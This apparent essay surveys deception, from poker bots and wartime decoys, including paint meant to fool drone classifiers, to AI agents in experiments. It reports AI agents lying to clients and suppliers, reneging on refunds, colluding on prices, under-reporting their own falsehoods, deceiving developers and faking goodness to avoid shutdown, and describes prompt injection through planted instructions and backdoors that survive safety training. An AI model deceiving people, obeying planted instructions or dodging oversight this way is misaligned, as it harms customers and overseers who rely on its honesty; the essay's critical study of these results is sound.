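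These figures cover only what the sites detected, so they don't show how much bots win in total. A bot can do harm even if it plays far worse than Libratus. Suppose it wins 5 big blinds per 100 hands at tables where the big blind is $2. Fifty copies that each play 1,000 hands a day would take $5,000 a day from the other players. The bots' bluffs are within the rules of poker. The forbidden deception is each account's claim to belong to a person who is playing his own hand.

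### Does a program's bluff count as deception?

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) lists Pluribus among systems that learned to deceive. In the hand it cites, Pluribus made a large bet without the best cards and the professionals folded. The paper defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something other than the truth. By this definition, a program can deceive without beliefs or goals of its own.

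An obvious reply is that the players had agreed to a game in which a bet is not a promise, so a bluff is a legal move, like a feint in fencing, and is not evidence about honesty elsewhere. This seems right for Pluribus, which can only fold, check, call and bet, and so has no opportunity to be honest or dishonest outside poker. It may still have deceived the professionals. Unlike the caller in von Neumann's model, they didn't know how often their opponent bluffed, and some may have guessed wrong.

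The programs learned to bet weak hands because opponents sometimes folded better ones. Other programs could learn to mislead in the same way if they have private information and training rewards them for winning, even if no one has agreed to play a game.

Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, take a middle position. They see little to worry about when deception stays within a limited setting and the participants know about it in advance. But they argue that the methods carry over to fraud and identity theft, and cite a review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games. Poker is a weak example of that carry-over. A program that builds a player's trust in order to betray it could be useful to a fraudster, but a poker bluff doesn't rely on trust, since everyone at the table expects bluffs.

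The question matters more for language models, because the same model can play poker and answer a customer's questions. So far, their poker results are weak evidence of how honest they are, because a model that rarely bluffs may just play badly, and one that bluffs well may be following the rules of the game. A better test would be to train a model to bluff and then check whether its answers outside the game became less truthful.

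## Decoys against drones and machine vision, from 2022

In the war in Ukraine, both armies put decoys in front of drone cameras. Software that helps a drone find targets has to interpret the images from those cameras, whereas a poker program never has to work out whether a card is real. Both armies also still try to deceive each other's commanders, as armies did in 1944, although it is now much harder to hide the troops that a plan depends on.

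### Armies that can't hide

A column of vehicles gives off heat, dust, noise and radio signals. Ryan and Singer (2025) write in *The Future of Deception in War* that many people can now detect these. Armies have drones and satellites, companies sell satellite images, and amateurs use a free NASA fire-detection service to judge where artillery is firing. Precise weapons can strike very soon afterwards, so a commander who gathers troops for an attack risks losing them before it starts.

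Constant observation makes decoys more useful because they work by being seen. But more sensors also make them harder to build, as Jones's lemma predicts.

Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) quotes Christian Brose, head of strategy at the arms company Anduril, who expected hiding to become far more difficult, "if not impossible". Ryan and Singer think talk of a transparent battlefield is exaggerated, because Ukraine has achieved surprise several times.

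On 29 August 2022, Ukraine's southern command announced an offensive towards Kherson, in the south. In September, Ukraine broke through Russian lines near Kharkiv, in the north-east. The Cove's *Ukrainian Kharkiv Counter Offensive and Information Operations* lists the announcement as part of a disinformation operation, along with a hunt for Russian informants around Kharkiv. The Russians already expected an attack on Kherson. The Conversation's *Ukraine's rapid advance against Russia shows mastery of 3 essential skills* says Ukraine strengthened that belief with public statements and with strikes that isolated Russian troops along the Dnieper. This is an example of Magruder's principle. Russia appears to have moved a large part of its elite troops south. Modern War Institute's *The Kherson Ruse* reports that many Russian soldiers fled when the attack came in the north-east, some by bicycle.

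The threat to Kherson was also real, since Ukraine attacked there and retook the city that November. Russia therefore had good reason to defend it, and it is hard to tell how much the announcements added. The surprise was not complete either. A Ukrainian soldier quoted in The Economist's *A lightning offensive near Kharkiv could mark a turning-point in the war* saw Russian columns leave the area after heavy shelling on 4 and 5 September, before the attack. Some Russians in the area apparently knew what was coming, even if the generals who placed the reserves did not.

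According to a study that Ryan and Singer quote, the Russians learned from leaked documents, public statements and intercepted communications where Ukraine's failed 2023 counteroffensive would come and roughly when. Ukraine kept the plan so secret from its own units that they often understood it less well than the Russian commanders did.

In 2024 Ukraine couldn't hide the troops it was gathering in its Sumy region, so it used a plausible cover story, that they were there to defend the region against a Russian attack. The troops then crossed the border into Kursk. Whaley had recommended cover stories of this kind.

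In June 2025 Ukraine hid small drones in lorries near Russian air bases. The drones blew up about a dozen of Russia's most valuable aircraft, according to Singer's *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn't Ready* (2025). In Bell and Whaley's scheme this is repackaging, because anyone could see the lorries but they looked like ordinary freight.

### A false call for help

Small units can also use deception to gather information. On the night of 5 January 2025, soldiers at a Ukrainian command post in Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, needed to know who held a trench at Kotlyne that their men were due to occupy the next day. They knew the Russians were listening to their radio, so one soldier pretended to be in the trench and called for help, as he describes in War on the Rocks. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two figures leaving a bunker with a third, unarmed person,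 apparently a prisoner, and starting to search the trench. The Russians held it and were looking for the soldier who had called.

The command post would have learned much less if nobody had come out. Suppose it thought the two sides equally likely to hold the trench, and that Russians there would come out to check 60% of the time. Seeing nobody would then lower the chance that the Russians held it only from 50% to 29%.

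The call took almost no effort, although Russians who compared it with the empty trench could have learned to distrust that radio channel. The unit kept using the method, pretending to hold some positions while it evacuated survivors from others. The only source for the story is this soldier's account. He later founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in his article's wider argument that armies need more of them.

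Before an attack near Lyptsi in December 2024, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind the Russian lines that played recordings of Ukrainian soldiers talking. The attack came somewhere else, and only robots crossed the front line. Opinio Juris describes using generative AI to fake messages and electronic signals, which would let a few people imitate many more.

### What a decoy has to earn

Both armies also use physical dummies. According to Berliner Zeitung, the Ukrainian steel company Metinvest said in August 2023 that it had delivered 250 replica guns and radars to the army. In 2024 the head of Ukraine's air force said that Russian missiles had hit dummy aircraft and dummy Patriot air defence systems. Both statements come from the side that made the dummies. Russia has painted images of aircraft on the ground at its air bases.

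Since 2024 Russia has also flown unarmed decoy drones, including the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, among its armed ones. Both carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar waves back towards their source and makes the decoy look much like an armed drone on radar. War on the Rocks cites press reports that decoys made up half of the drones in these attacks, and puts their price at under $10,000 each.

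If a decoy costs *D* and each weapon the enemy uses on it costs *C*, it pays for itself once it draws an average of

$$n=\frac{D}{C}$$

weapons. For a $10,000 decoy, the numbers are:

| Weapon the decoy draws | Price of the weapon | Average number needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Surface-to-air missile | $500,000 | 0.02 |
| Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone | $2,500 | 4 |
| Small attack drone | $400 | 25 |

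A Russian foam decoy is worth its price even if it draws a missile only 2% of the time, so Ukraine developed cheaper interceptors such as the Sting. A decoy costs about as much as four Stings, and one hit destroys it. Any interceptor at the Sting's price that hits more than a quarter of the time therefore costs less per decoy destroyed, on average, than the decoy itself.

The cost comparison is even less favorable for decoys on the ground, which face small attack drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. High-end inflatable vehicles cost $10,000 to $100,000, so even the least expensive would have to draw 25 drones at $400 each to break even. The true number is somewhat lower, because the $400 price, which comes from the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, leaves out the explosive and special sensors. The soldier from Kotlyne would like a small device that imitates heat and radio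 signals for a fraction of $400, but concedes that nobody has documented one in use.

This arithmetic omits the value of the real equipment that a decoy protects. Suppose a $1 million gun stands among four $10,000 dummies, and the enemy has one missile, which always hits but can't tell them apart. The gun survives 80% of the time, so $40,000 worth of dummies saves $800,000 on average, however little the missile cost.

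It also omits the armed drones that get through. Suppose a defender has 60 interceptors that never miss. It can shoot down all of 50 armed drones. If 50 identical-looking decoys fly with them, 40 drones get through, and on average 20 of those are armed. If the attacker had instead spent the decoy money on more armed drones at $50,000 each, it would have had only ten more, and the defender could have shot down all 60.

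Comparing the price of a decoy with that of the missile fired at it also leaves out the time analysts spend checking false targets and the surprise that a well-placed dummy can help achieve. The missile may also be impossible to replace before the next night, whatever it cost. The comparison omits some of the expense of using decoys too, such as the soldiers and vehicles an army needs to move them.

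### Inflatable aircraft from China

Much cheaper decoys are on sale. In November 2026 the *Daily Telegraph* reported finding Chinese-made inflatable aircraft, tanks and missile launchers on Chinese and Russian shopping sites. El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* says some of the aircraft cost a few hundred dollars. A $300 inflatable pays for itself if it has a three-in-four chance of drawing a $400 attack drone.

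One maker, Gauss, advertises models that imitate the heat and radio signals of real equipment. According to HuffPost Greece's *Ρωσία*, the company also claims that its products have been tested in combat and can deceive radar. These are sales claims, and a decoy that sells for a few hundred dollars may imitate only the equipment's shape.

It is also unclear how many decoys Russia has bought. TechRadar's *Russia is turning to Chinese-made inflatable tanks, jets and fake airfields* reports that Russia imported at least $121.8 million of Chinese goods under the customs code that covers decoys, but the code also covers camping and sports equipment, so the figure is a poor measure of military spending. Earlier evidence shows some Chinese-made decoys in Russian service, but not how often Ukraine has fired at them.

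### Stripes and dummy gunners

American military doctrine treats the enemy commander as the target of a deception and his sensors only as a way to reach him. The soldier from Kotlyne argues that armies should now also try to mislead the software between the sensors and the commander. Ryan and Singer likewise expect armies to target the algorithms that help people decide.

Sources disagree about how much that software decides. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (2025) described drones that could store an image of a target and follow it after losing contact with their operator, but still relied on a person to tell targets apart. By late 2026 Russian military bloggers wrote that the American Hornet-2 drones used by Ukraine could identify targets by themselves. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology programme, says that software can help recognise a target but that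 a person approves every attack.

Such drones use a classifier, a program that learns from labelled pictures to sort new ones into categories. An army can try to make the classifier miss a real target or mistake a decoy for one.

The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get Dazzle Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (June 2026) shows Russian army lorries painted with zebra stripes in an attempt to confuse drones that use AI to recognise targets. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer, explains in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the stripes push a lorry "out of distribution", meaning it no longer looks like the pictures the drone's classifier was trained on. Russia had earlier laid tyres on its aircraft to confuse missiles that compare the view ahead with a stored image.

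Humphreys expects any one pattern to work only briefly, because developers can retrain the classifier on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles. Retraining might make striped lorries easier to identify as military, since few civilian lorries have stripes. The Russians put their pattern on ordinary supply lorries, and photographs soon spread on social media. Axelrod's rule would instead suggest saving a new pattern for an important convoy.

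A pro-war Russian channel quoted in Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026) doubted that the paint would affect current algorithms. It also makes no difference to a thermal camera, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*. A person can spot a striped lorry very easily, but the stripes could still help if software chooses which images that person looks at.

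In November 2026, UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* reported that Russia was parking pickup trucks beside roads in occupied Ukraine, with uniformed mannequins standing at mock machine guns. These decoys imitate the mobile crews that Russia uses to shoot down drones. Ukraine had been attacking supply lorries on these roads since the spring, and had later begun attacking the gun crews too.

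Ukrainian observers think the mannequins are meant to fool drones with machine vision, but that is a guess. UNIAN's *Росіяни розставляють на передовій манекени-приманки для fpv-дронів* shows that Russian troops were already putting out mannequins in 2024, when they were probably meant to fool human drone pilots. Keir Giles of the think tank Chatham House pointed out that Russian soldiers often play dead when they see a drone, so a few dummies could make a pilot unsure what to attack. Geekweek's *Manekiny zamiast żołnierzy. Rosjanie znaleźli nowy sposób na ukraińskie drony* suggests that the mannequins also make the Russian force look larger and waste analysts' time. Real gun crews shoot drones down, so a dummy crew might keep drones away from the road instead of attracting them.

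Nobody has published a measurement of how well the stripes or the mannequins work. The soldier from Kotlyne saw people react to his radio call, but he calls his claims about classifiers hypotheses, because outsiders can't see a classifier's output. A fair test would compare the losses of striped and plain lorries on the same roads, but neither army releases those figures.

Developers can retrain classifiers to reject mannequins too, but this may be harder than training them to recognise striped lorries, because the more a mannequin looks like a soldier, the more real soldiers a stricter classifier will reject. Intelligence analysts face the same problem with captured documents, since stricter tests for fakes reject more genuine documents.

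### Reflexive control and Operation Vivaldi

Swarms of decoys use up interceptors without leading the defender to any particular decision. Reflexive control, a more ambitious concept from Soviet and Russian military practice, means feeding an opponent information that leads him to reason his own way to the decision the deceiver wants. To do this, the deceiver has to know what the opponent already believes and how he interprets evidence. The double agents' reports about soldiers' badges worked in much the same way in 1944.

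War on the Rocks gives Operation Vivaldi as a recent example. In the operation's third stage, in September 2026, Ukraine's Third Army Corps captured the eastern village of Nove and the heights around it. Interfax-Ukraine's *3rd Army Corps liberates 5 settlements in Vivaldi operation* reports the corps' claim that it retook 51 square kilometres, inflicted 2,000 losses and captured more than 250 Russians in this stage. Its commander, Andriy Biletsky, said the Russians had expected the main attack between Shandryholove and Zelena Dolyna and used up their reserves in counterattacks there.

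The corps has a team that gathers information from all its units and plans what the Russians will see. According to the corps's account in Новини.LIVE's *Заявления Билецкого помогли скрыть замысел операции "Вивальди"*, Russian analysts expected a bluff, so the team showed them one where they expected it.

The account doesn't explain exactly how this worked. The corps may have made its preparations near Nove look like a feint, so that the analysts dismissed them. That would be Pavel's trick on the train to Pinsk, and it depends on knowing how far the opponent will reason. An analyst would have defended Nove if he took the preparations at face value, or if he suspected that the corps wanted him to see a feint.

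The gains on the ground have some outside support. In *Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps took the lessons of the failed 2023 counteroffensive*, an article for a Ukrainian news site, Axe (2026) reports that in five months the operation reversed 18 months of Russian advances towards the city of Sloviansk. But he credits a different method, advancing a kilometre at a time under cover of drones and aircraft. The corps says it disrupted or suppressed about 20,000 Russian drones and blew up strongpoints with remote-controlled armoured vehicles. These actions could explain the capture of Nove even if the deception failed.

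So far, only the corps has claimed that the Russians were deceived. Even if the Russians did send their reserves to Shandryholove, that doesn't show why they sent them. The same problem arises with the German divisions in Norway in 1944. Historians of Fortitude can read decrypted German messages, but nothing comparable is public for Vivaldi.

The corps's account of Vivaldi calls for further caution because the corps may have written it partly for the Russians, who can read it too. According to the corps, Biletsky's public statements during Vivaldi about how he had misled the Russians in another operation, Dolphin, were themselves part of the deception.

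## Artificial agents that deceive and are deceived, from 2022

A poker program can mislead people only with its bets. In 2022 Meta released results for Cicero, a program that negotiated in ordinary English. Its designers had tried to make it honest. Since then, researchers have used language models as bidders, shopkeepers and impostors, and have counted how often the models say something false.

### How Cicero was meant to be honest

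Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players fight over a map of Europe. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs and then all move at once. They don't have to do what they said they would. A unit can support another player's unit, so players need allies, but only one can win outright.

A program that learns only by playing against itself can develop habits that no human ally would understand. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, therefore trained the language model in their program, Cicero, on messages from about 40,000 human games. A separate planner predicted every player's moves and chose Cicero's. The language model then wrote messages to fit the planned moves, which the designers called intents.

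People often lie in Diplomacy, so a model that simply copied their messages would lie too. The designers took several precautions:

- To label the human messages with intents, they used a model trained only on situations in which a lie detector judged the player truthful.
- During play, they gave the language model the move that Cicero actually planned for the current turn.
- A filter deleted messages that contradicted the plan.

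Experts judged that about 7% of Cicero's unfiltered messages didn't fit its plan, and in a separate test the filter caught 65% of such messages. If both rates held in real games, about 3% of the messages Cicero sent, or four per game, contradicted its plan. These errors could mislead an ally just as a lie would.

A message could also be true when Cicero sent it and false by the end of the turn. Cicero recalculated its plan after every message and played the latest version. It chose the move *a* with the highest value of

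$$u(a)+0.003\,\ln\tau(a),$$

where *u*(*a*) is the expected result and *τ*(*a*) is the probability that a person would make that move after the same conversation. Suppose an outright win counts as 1, and the agreed move is 100 times as likely as a betrayal. The second term then favours keeping the agreement by only 0.003 × ln 100, or about 0.014. Cicero would break its word for any larger gain.

Another filter removed messages that would hurt Cicero's position, such as one that warned an opponent of an attack. Cicero was therefore designed to dissimulate, although the filter didn't make any message false.

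### What Cicero did in its games

Cicero averaged 25.8% in 40 online games against 82 people, who averaged 12.4%. Bakhtin and colleagues described its dialogue as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners".

Park and colleagues found several deceptions in the transcripts that the original paper had not reported. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea, and told Germany that they were ready to attack. In the same game, it agreed on a demilitarised zone with England and soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. After a ten-minute outage, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

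Park and colleagues call the North Sea promise premeditated because Cicero had made its plan with Germany first. But Cicero may not have planned the promise as a trick. Its designers supplied its real plan only for the current turn, and for later turns they used a model that imitated human players. A promise to help England if someone invaded is largely about later turns, so Cicero may have copied the kind of promise that people make in that position. The excuse about the girlfriend had nothing to do with moves, so the precautions based on intents could not have prevented it.

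Under this explanation, Cicero was less calculating but no more trustworthy, because it misled England either way. The precautions meant to prevent this covered too little of what Cicero could say.

Meta replied that the game allows this. According to a Futurism article reposted by Prophecy Update (2024), the company told the *New York Post* that its models were "trained solely to play the game Diplomacy". That is a fair answer to the fear that Cicero itself will defraud people, but it doesn't address the narrower complaint that Meta had described the program as largely honest.

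### Was Cicero good at deceiving?

The survey by Park and colleagues appeared in the journal *Patterns* in May 2024. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study claims current AI systems are already capable of tricking and manipulating* (2024) summarised it as saying that Cicero won by playing dirty. A handful of transcripts show that Cicero sometimes deceived people, but they don't establish how often it did so or whether that was why it won.

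Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to measure broken commitments and persuasion. They ran 24 games that mixed copies of Cicero with people, and asked the people to enter their planned moves before each negotiation. A program then extracted promises and suggestions from the messages. They counted a broken commitment when a player promised one move and made another, and persuasion when a player dropped their own plan and made a move that someone had suggested.

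Cicero won nearly every game, but it deceived and persuaded people less than they did each other. The people marked 318 of their own 7,395 messages as lies, or about 4%, and suspected a lie in 1,167 of the messages they received. The counts of broken promises are approximate because the program that analyzed the messages made a fair number of mistakes.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three of the seven players could send messages. The most useful kind of message gained a player an average of 0.2 supply centres, the territories that decide the game, and the true effect may be zero. Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Jonathan Gratch, a researcher quoted in USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Meta’s algorithm tackles both language and strategy in a classic board game*, had already doubted how much the dialogue contributed. Cicero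 probably won mainly by moving its pieces well, with little help from its lies. However, games between copies of Cicero can't show how much talking helps against people.

### Playing without saying so

Cicero also misled its opponents about what it was. The website had told its users that it took part in AI research, but the designers revealed Cicero's presence only after the study. No player said during a game that they thought they were playing a program. Players could reliably identify Cicero in the games run by Wongkamjan and colleagues, where they had to judge who was artificial. The original players, by contrast, had only five minutes per turn and no particular reason to look for a program.

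An agent can be at a disadvantage if it admits to being a machine. According to the USC Information Sciences Institute, people lied to Cicero more once they recognised it as a machine. Park and colleagues nevertheless want laws requiring AI systems to identify themselves.

Cimpeanu and Stewart (2023), in *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents*, modelled how much honesty would hinder an agent with good intentions. In their simulation, one person proposes how to split a sum, and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing. People copy those who earn more, and if left alone they end up offering almost nothing. The simulation adds a minority of artificial agents that reward generous offers. This sometimes makes everyone fair, sometimes changes nothing, and sometimes teaches people to be fair to machines but selfish towards each other.

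The machines could still get the best outcome under a wide range of assumptions when simulated people could recognise them and treat them differently. In a second game, about repeated donations, the machines' task was easier when they hid that they were machines. Disclosure can therefore put machines at a disadvantage in some settings, but the model can't show how large that disadvantage would be with real people.

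### Agents bidding for contracts

Meta tried to prevent deception, but in *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) let six language models choose whether to deceive. Each of their 50 scenarios has a client with a job to offer and two competing bidders, whose private profiles list their real skills, costs and timelines. GPT-4o plays the client and sees only what the bidders say. Another copy of GPT-4o audits their claims against the profiles.

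The bidders' only goal was to win. In one condition, the researchers didn't mention deception, so any deception was unprompted. In the other, they explicitly permitted it. The table shows the results when each bidder made a single proposal, and the bidders' win rate after they revised their own instructions once.

| Model | Sessions with a falsehood, unprompted | Sessions with a falsehood, permitted | Wins, unprompted | Wins, permitted | Wins after one revision, unprompted |
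|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 98% | 6% | 8% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 94% | 4% | 6% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Max | 88% | 94% | 8% | 12% | 44% |
| Kimi K2 | 88% | 94% | 2% | 0% | 32% |
| Grok 4 | 86% | 90% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84% | 92% | 4% | 4% | 20% |

The models deceived by default, typically making three or more false claims per session. Permission to deceive made them do so slightly more but hardly changed how often they won (one contract in 50 is two percentage points). The win rates were apparently so low because the tested bidder was less capable than its rival. When bidders could question each other over several rounds, permission did not raise the win rate in any of the seven pairings, and in one the rate fell from 80% to 66%.

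For the revision, a model read the record of one session, wrote down what it had learned and changed its instructions to match. A single revision raised the win rates severalfold. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception wins when agents improve themselves.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Nearly every session already contained a falsehood before the revision, so the share of sessions with one had little room to rise. The share of turns with deceptive content did rise, from 64% to 78% for GPT-5. But a model that has seen what its client responds to may also win more for reasons other than deception. When the researchers steered the revision towards honesty, Gemini won every contract, although the auditor still found deception in about 40% of its turns.

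Ying and colleagues also argue that deceptive strategies transfer better to new tasks. Qwen won in all nine new scenarios after a revision that encouraged deception, and in six of them after one that encouraged honesty.

The result depends on the client as much as on the bidders. GPT-4o, as the client, had no way to check a claim, and a bidder that lied lost no future business. A sensible client in that position would give the bidders' claims little weight and ask for references or a guarantee. The experiment shows that these models, which newer ones have since replaced, lied readily when there was no penalty for it. It didn't test how they would behave towards a client who checked.

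### Hidden roles

In the game Among Us, a few impostors secretly kill their crewmates, and the survivors meet to discuss whom to throw out. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) had copies of Llama 3.2 play 1,100 games of a text version, with four to eight players in each. They didn't instruct the impostors to lie, but impostors have reason to, since one who confesses will probably be voted out.

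Another language model, Gemini, classified what the players said. Of the statements it counted as deceptive, 91.2% were equivocation, meaning vague or evasive remarks, such as a player saying they had been near a room but hadn't really seen anything. Outright falsehoods made up 2.2%. None of the kinds of deception predicted who won.

Milkowski and Weninger suggest that training penalises plain falsehoods but not vagueness. That is plausible, but the classifier also found equivocation among the innocent crewmates, so some of it may just be this model's usual style. They found more equivocation in games with more ejections and interpret this as a response to suspicion. Longer games could produce the same pattern, because they leave time for more ejections and more equivocation.

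The bidders made several false claims in a typical session, while the impostors mostly avoided them. The models, tasks and classifiers all differed, so neither rate measures how often language models deceive in general.

Agents can learn to mislead without words. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) built a game in which four blue soldiers try to rescue a general, one red soldier tries to find and kill him, and one green soldier cuts wood. The soldiers can only move and shoot, and the blue ones can't see who is on which team.

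In half of the training runs, the researchers rewarded the red soldier for misleading others. The reward for an action was −ln *ρ*, where

$$\rho=\frac{\text{probability that a red soldier would do this}}{\text{average probability over all the roles it might have}}.$$

Suppose a blue soldier thinks a stranger is equally likely to be red or green. In the stranger's position, a red soldier would walk north 10% of the time and a green one 30%, so the average is 20% and *ρ* is 0.5. If the stranger walks north, the probability that it is red falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and a red soldier who makes that move earns a bonus of ln 2, or about 0.69.

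The bonus reward seems to have worked, but it didn't help the red soldier much. The blue soldiers gave other players' true roles an average probability of 0.71 without the bonus and 0.62 with it. Just counting the soldiers on each team would have given 0.66. The margins of error overlap, so the blue soldiers may not have done worse than that with the bonus. On a scale from −10 for a loss to 10 for a win, the red soldier's score rose from −8.7 to −7.2.

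Without the bonus for deception, the red soldier didn't learn to deceive. The green soldier did, although its goals didn't conflict with anyone else's. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had begun to imitate green, so green had to behave less like a green soldier to avoid being shot. An agent may not learn to deceive even when it has an incentive to, and the behaviour of other agents can create that incentive.

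### A vending business and a marketplace

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has language models run a simulated vending business for a year. In February 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 ended with about $8,000 on average, more than any earlier model. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The model promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, lied to suppliers to get better prices, and agreed on prices with competing agents.

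The instruction to do "whatever it takes" came close to permitting lies, though nobody told the model to lie. Andon Labs also noted signs that the model knew it was in a simulation. If so, it may have seen the unpaid customer more as an opponent in a game than as a person with a complaint. But a real business could easily give the same instruction, and an agent may misjudge whether its customers are real.

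In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (2025), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, some language models act for customers who want a meal or a repair, and others act for the businesses that serve them. The researchers had some businesses claim false awards or invent satisfied customers, and had others hide instructions in their messages telling the customer's agent to buy from them.

Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of the tricks, but GPT-4o and two smaller models sent all of their payments to the dishonest business when it used planted instructions. The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. A dishonest seller may therefore not need a false review if it can reply first.

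### Agents as targets

Planted instructions work because a language model receives its owner's orders and a stranger's web page as the same kind of text. If the page contains a command, the model may follow it. Honeypot operators can use this weakness to detect automated intruders, and thieves can use it to redirect payments.

In 2024 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues measured how often agents follow instructions planted by attackers, using AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which agents handle email, travel bookings and bank accounts. Attacks succeeded less than 25% of the time against the best agents, and 8% of the time when a second program looked for planted instructions. In 2025 Anthropic tested its own browser agent and found that such attacks worked 23.6% of the time without new safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. It later reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model in a different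 test.

Even a 1% success rate is risky for an agent that reads many pages. If each of 100 malicious pages has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. An attacker can also try many versions of an instruction with almost no effort, while the tests cover only the versions the testers thought of.

Ordinary lies can also deceive agents. In late 2025, journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* tested a language model that ran a real vending machine in their newsroom, set up by Anthropic and Andon Labs. They persuaded the model to give away its stock, partly by showing it forged documents from a company board, and the machine ended up more than $1,000 in debt. The agent accepted the documents even though they came from people who stood to gain from them, whereas a human shopkeeper might have phoned a board member to check.

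Cicero had a better defence against lies, though only within the game of Diplomacy. It used the conversation and the sender's interests to predict what the sender would do, rather than trying to decide whether a message was true. In one example, England offered to withdraw if Cicero emptied two of its own positions. Cicero left its armies there because moving them would have exposed it to attack. Jonathan May, who worked on the study of Cicero's diplomacy, said that it doesn't react much to what others say. That makes an agent hard to fool but also a poor ally.

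### Two reports from 2026

In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an agent had used fake identities. The usual defence of bluffing is that the players agreed to a game that allows it. That defence doesn't apply here, because someone dealing with a fake identity may not have agreed to any game.

In September OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal tests reportedly showed more deception. Holding back a finished product means giving up revenue, so the concern is harder to dismiss as publicity than a warning alone. But more deception in tests can mean that the model deceives more, that the tests detect more of it, or that the tasks offer more reasons to deceive. The testers would have to give an older model the same tests to distinguish these explanations. It would also matter whether they had instructed or permitted the model to deceive.

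### Why study deception in agents?

One published reason is that ordinary objectives can reward deception. Ward and colleagues cite a negotiating program from 2017 that learned to deceive by playing against itself, though nobody had designed it to. It pretended to want worthless items so that it could later give them up as a concession.

The example of the program that helps a human in order to stay switched on shows how strong the incentive to deceive can be. Let *k* be the number of points the program gains by staying on and loses by being shut down, which was 10 in the original example. A bad program scores 1 − *k* if it refuses to help and −1 + *k* if it pretends to be good. It therefore scores higher by pretending whenever *k* is more than 1, which is when staying on affects its score more than its choice of task does.

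Suppose the human also inspects the program, and discovers a bad one with probability *q*. A pretender then scores −1 + *k* − 2*qk* on average, and pretending still pays if

$$k(1-q)>1.$$

The inspection must succeed at least 90% of the time to remove the incentive to deceive when *k* = 10, but only half the time when *k* = 2. Overseers can thus reduce deception by inspecting better or by giving the program less reason to avoid being shut down.

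Aitchison and colleagues give a different reason, which is that agents will meet deceivers. They point out that cooperation depends on trust and that trust invites exploitation, and they give cyber-attacks, war, poker and everyday trade as examples. The results on planted instructions support this. An agent that handles money needs some defence against deception even if it never deceives anyone.

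People who oversee agents also depend on what the agents show and tell them. Park and colleagues describe an experiment with digital organisms in which a researcher removed any that reproduced too fast in a test. The organisms evolved to play dead during the test and reproduce quickly outside it. In the bidding experiment, the models could identify all of their own deceptions after an ordinary revision. After a revision that encouraged deception, Gemini and Qwen missed about 30% of theirs. An overseer who relied on asking those two models whether they had lied would have undercounted their deceptions.

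Starace and colleagues add that training may not remove deception once a model has learned it. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave in response to a particular trigger, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. One method taught the models to hide it better. Starace and colleagues infer that unplanned deception would be even harder to remove, but that doesn't follow, because a habit that a model picked up by accident could be easier to remove than one that researchers deliberately trained into it. Starace and colleagues also cite later work in which training against deception reduced it without eliminating it.

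### Objections to the evidence

Most of these results come from games, where players expect deception or nobody gets hurt, so they are limited evidence of how often agents will deceive customers or employers. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their bidders had no long-term reputation to protect. But games do provide good evidence about whether a safeguard works. If Cicero's precautions failed in a game with fixed rules and known moves, there is reason to doubt similar precautions in settings where an agent can do far more.

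Critics also object to describing programs in human terms. The researcher Thilo Hagendorff, for example, says that a language model can't have intentions in the human sense. Park and colleagues avoid this objection by defining deception by its effects. Milkowski and Weninger likewise say that training can produce the impostors' evasions without any intention to mislead.

The objection is stronger against Ying and colleagues, who say that agents rationalise their lies and deceive themselves. Their evidence is that some models labelled false claims as legitimate after the researchers steered them towards misleading tactics. The models may have just applied the new instructions to the labels. The count of unreported falsehoods is useful without any theory of self-deception.

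Prompts can also encourage the behaviour that researchers then report. The bidders' sole aim was to win, and Andon Labs told its shopkeeper to do whatever it took. In 2024 Alexander Meinke and colleagues found that several models would deceive their developers, but in most of those tests the researchers had told the models to achieve a goal no matter what. A few models still deceived without that instruction, though less often.

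Employers do set such goals, so these experiments have some value, but they would be more informative with a comparison in which lying gains nothing. If a bidder with the best profile still made three false claims, the cause would be carelessness or habit, whereas if it stopped, the incentive more likely caused the earlier ones.

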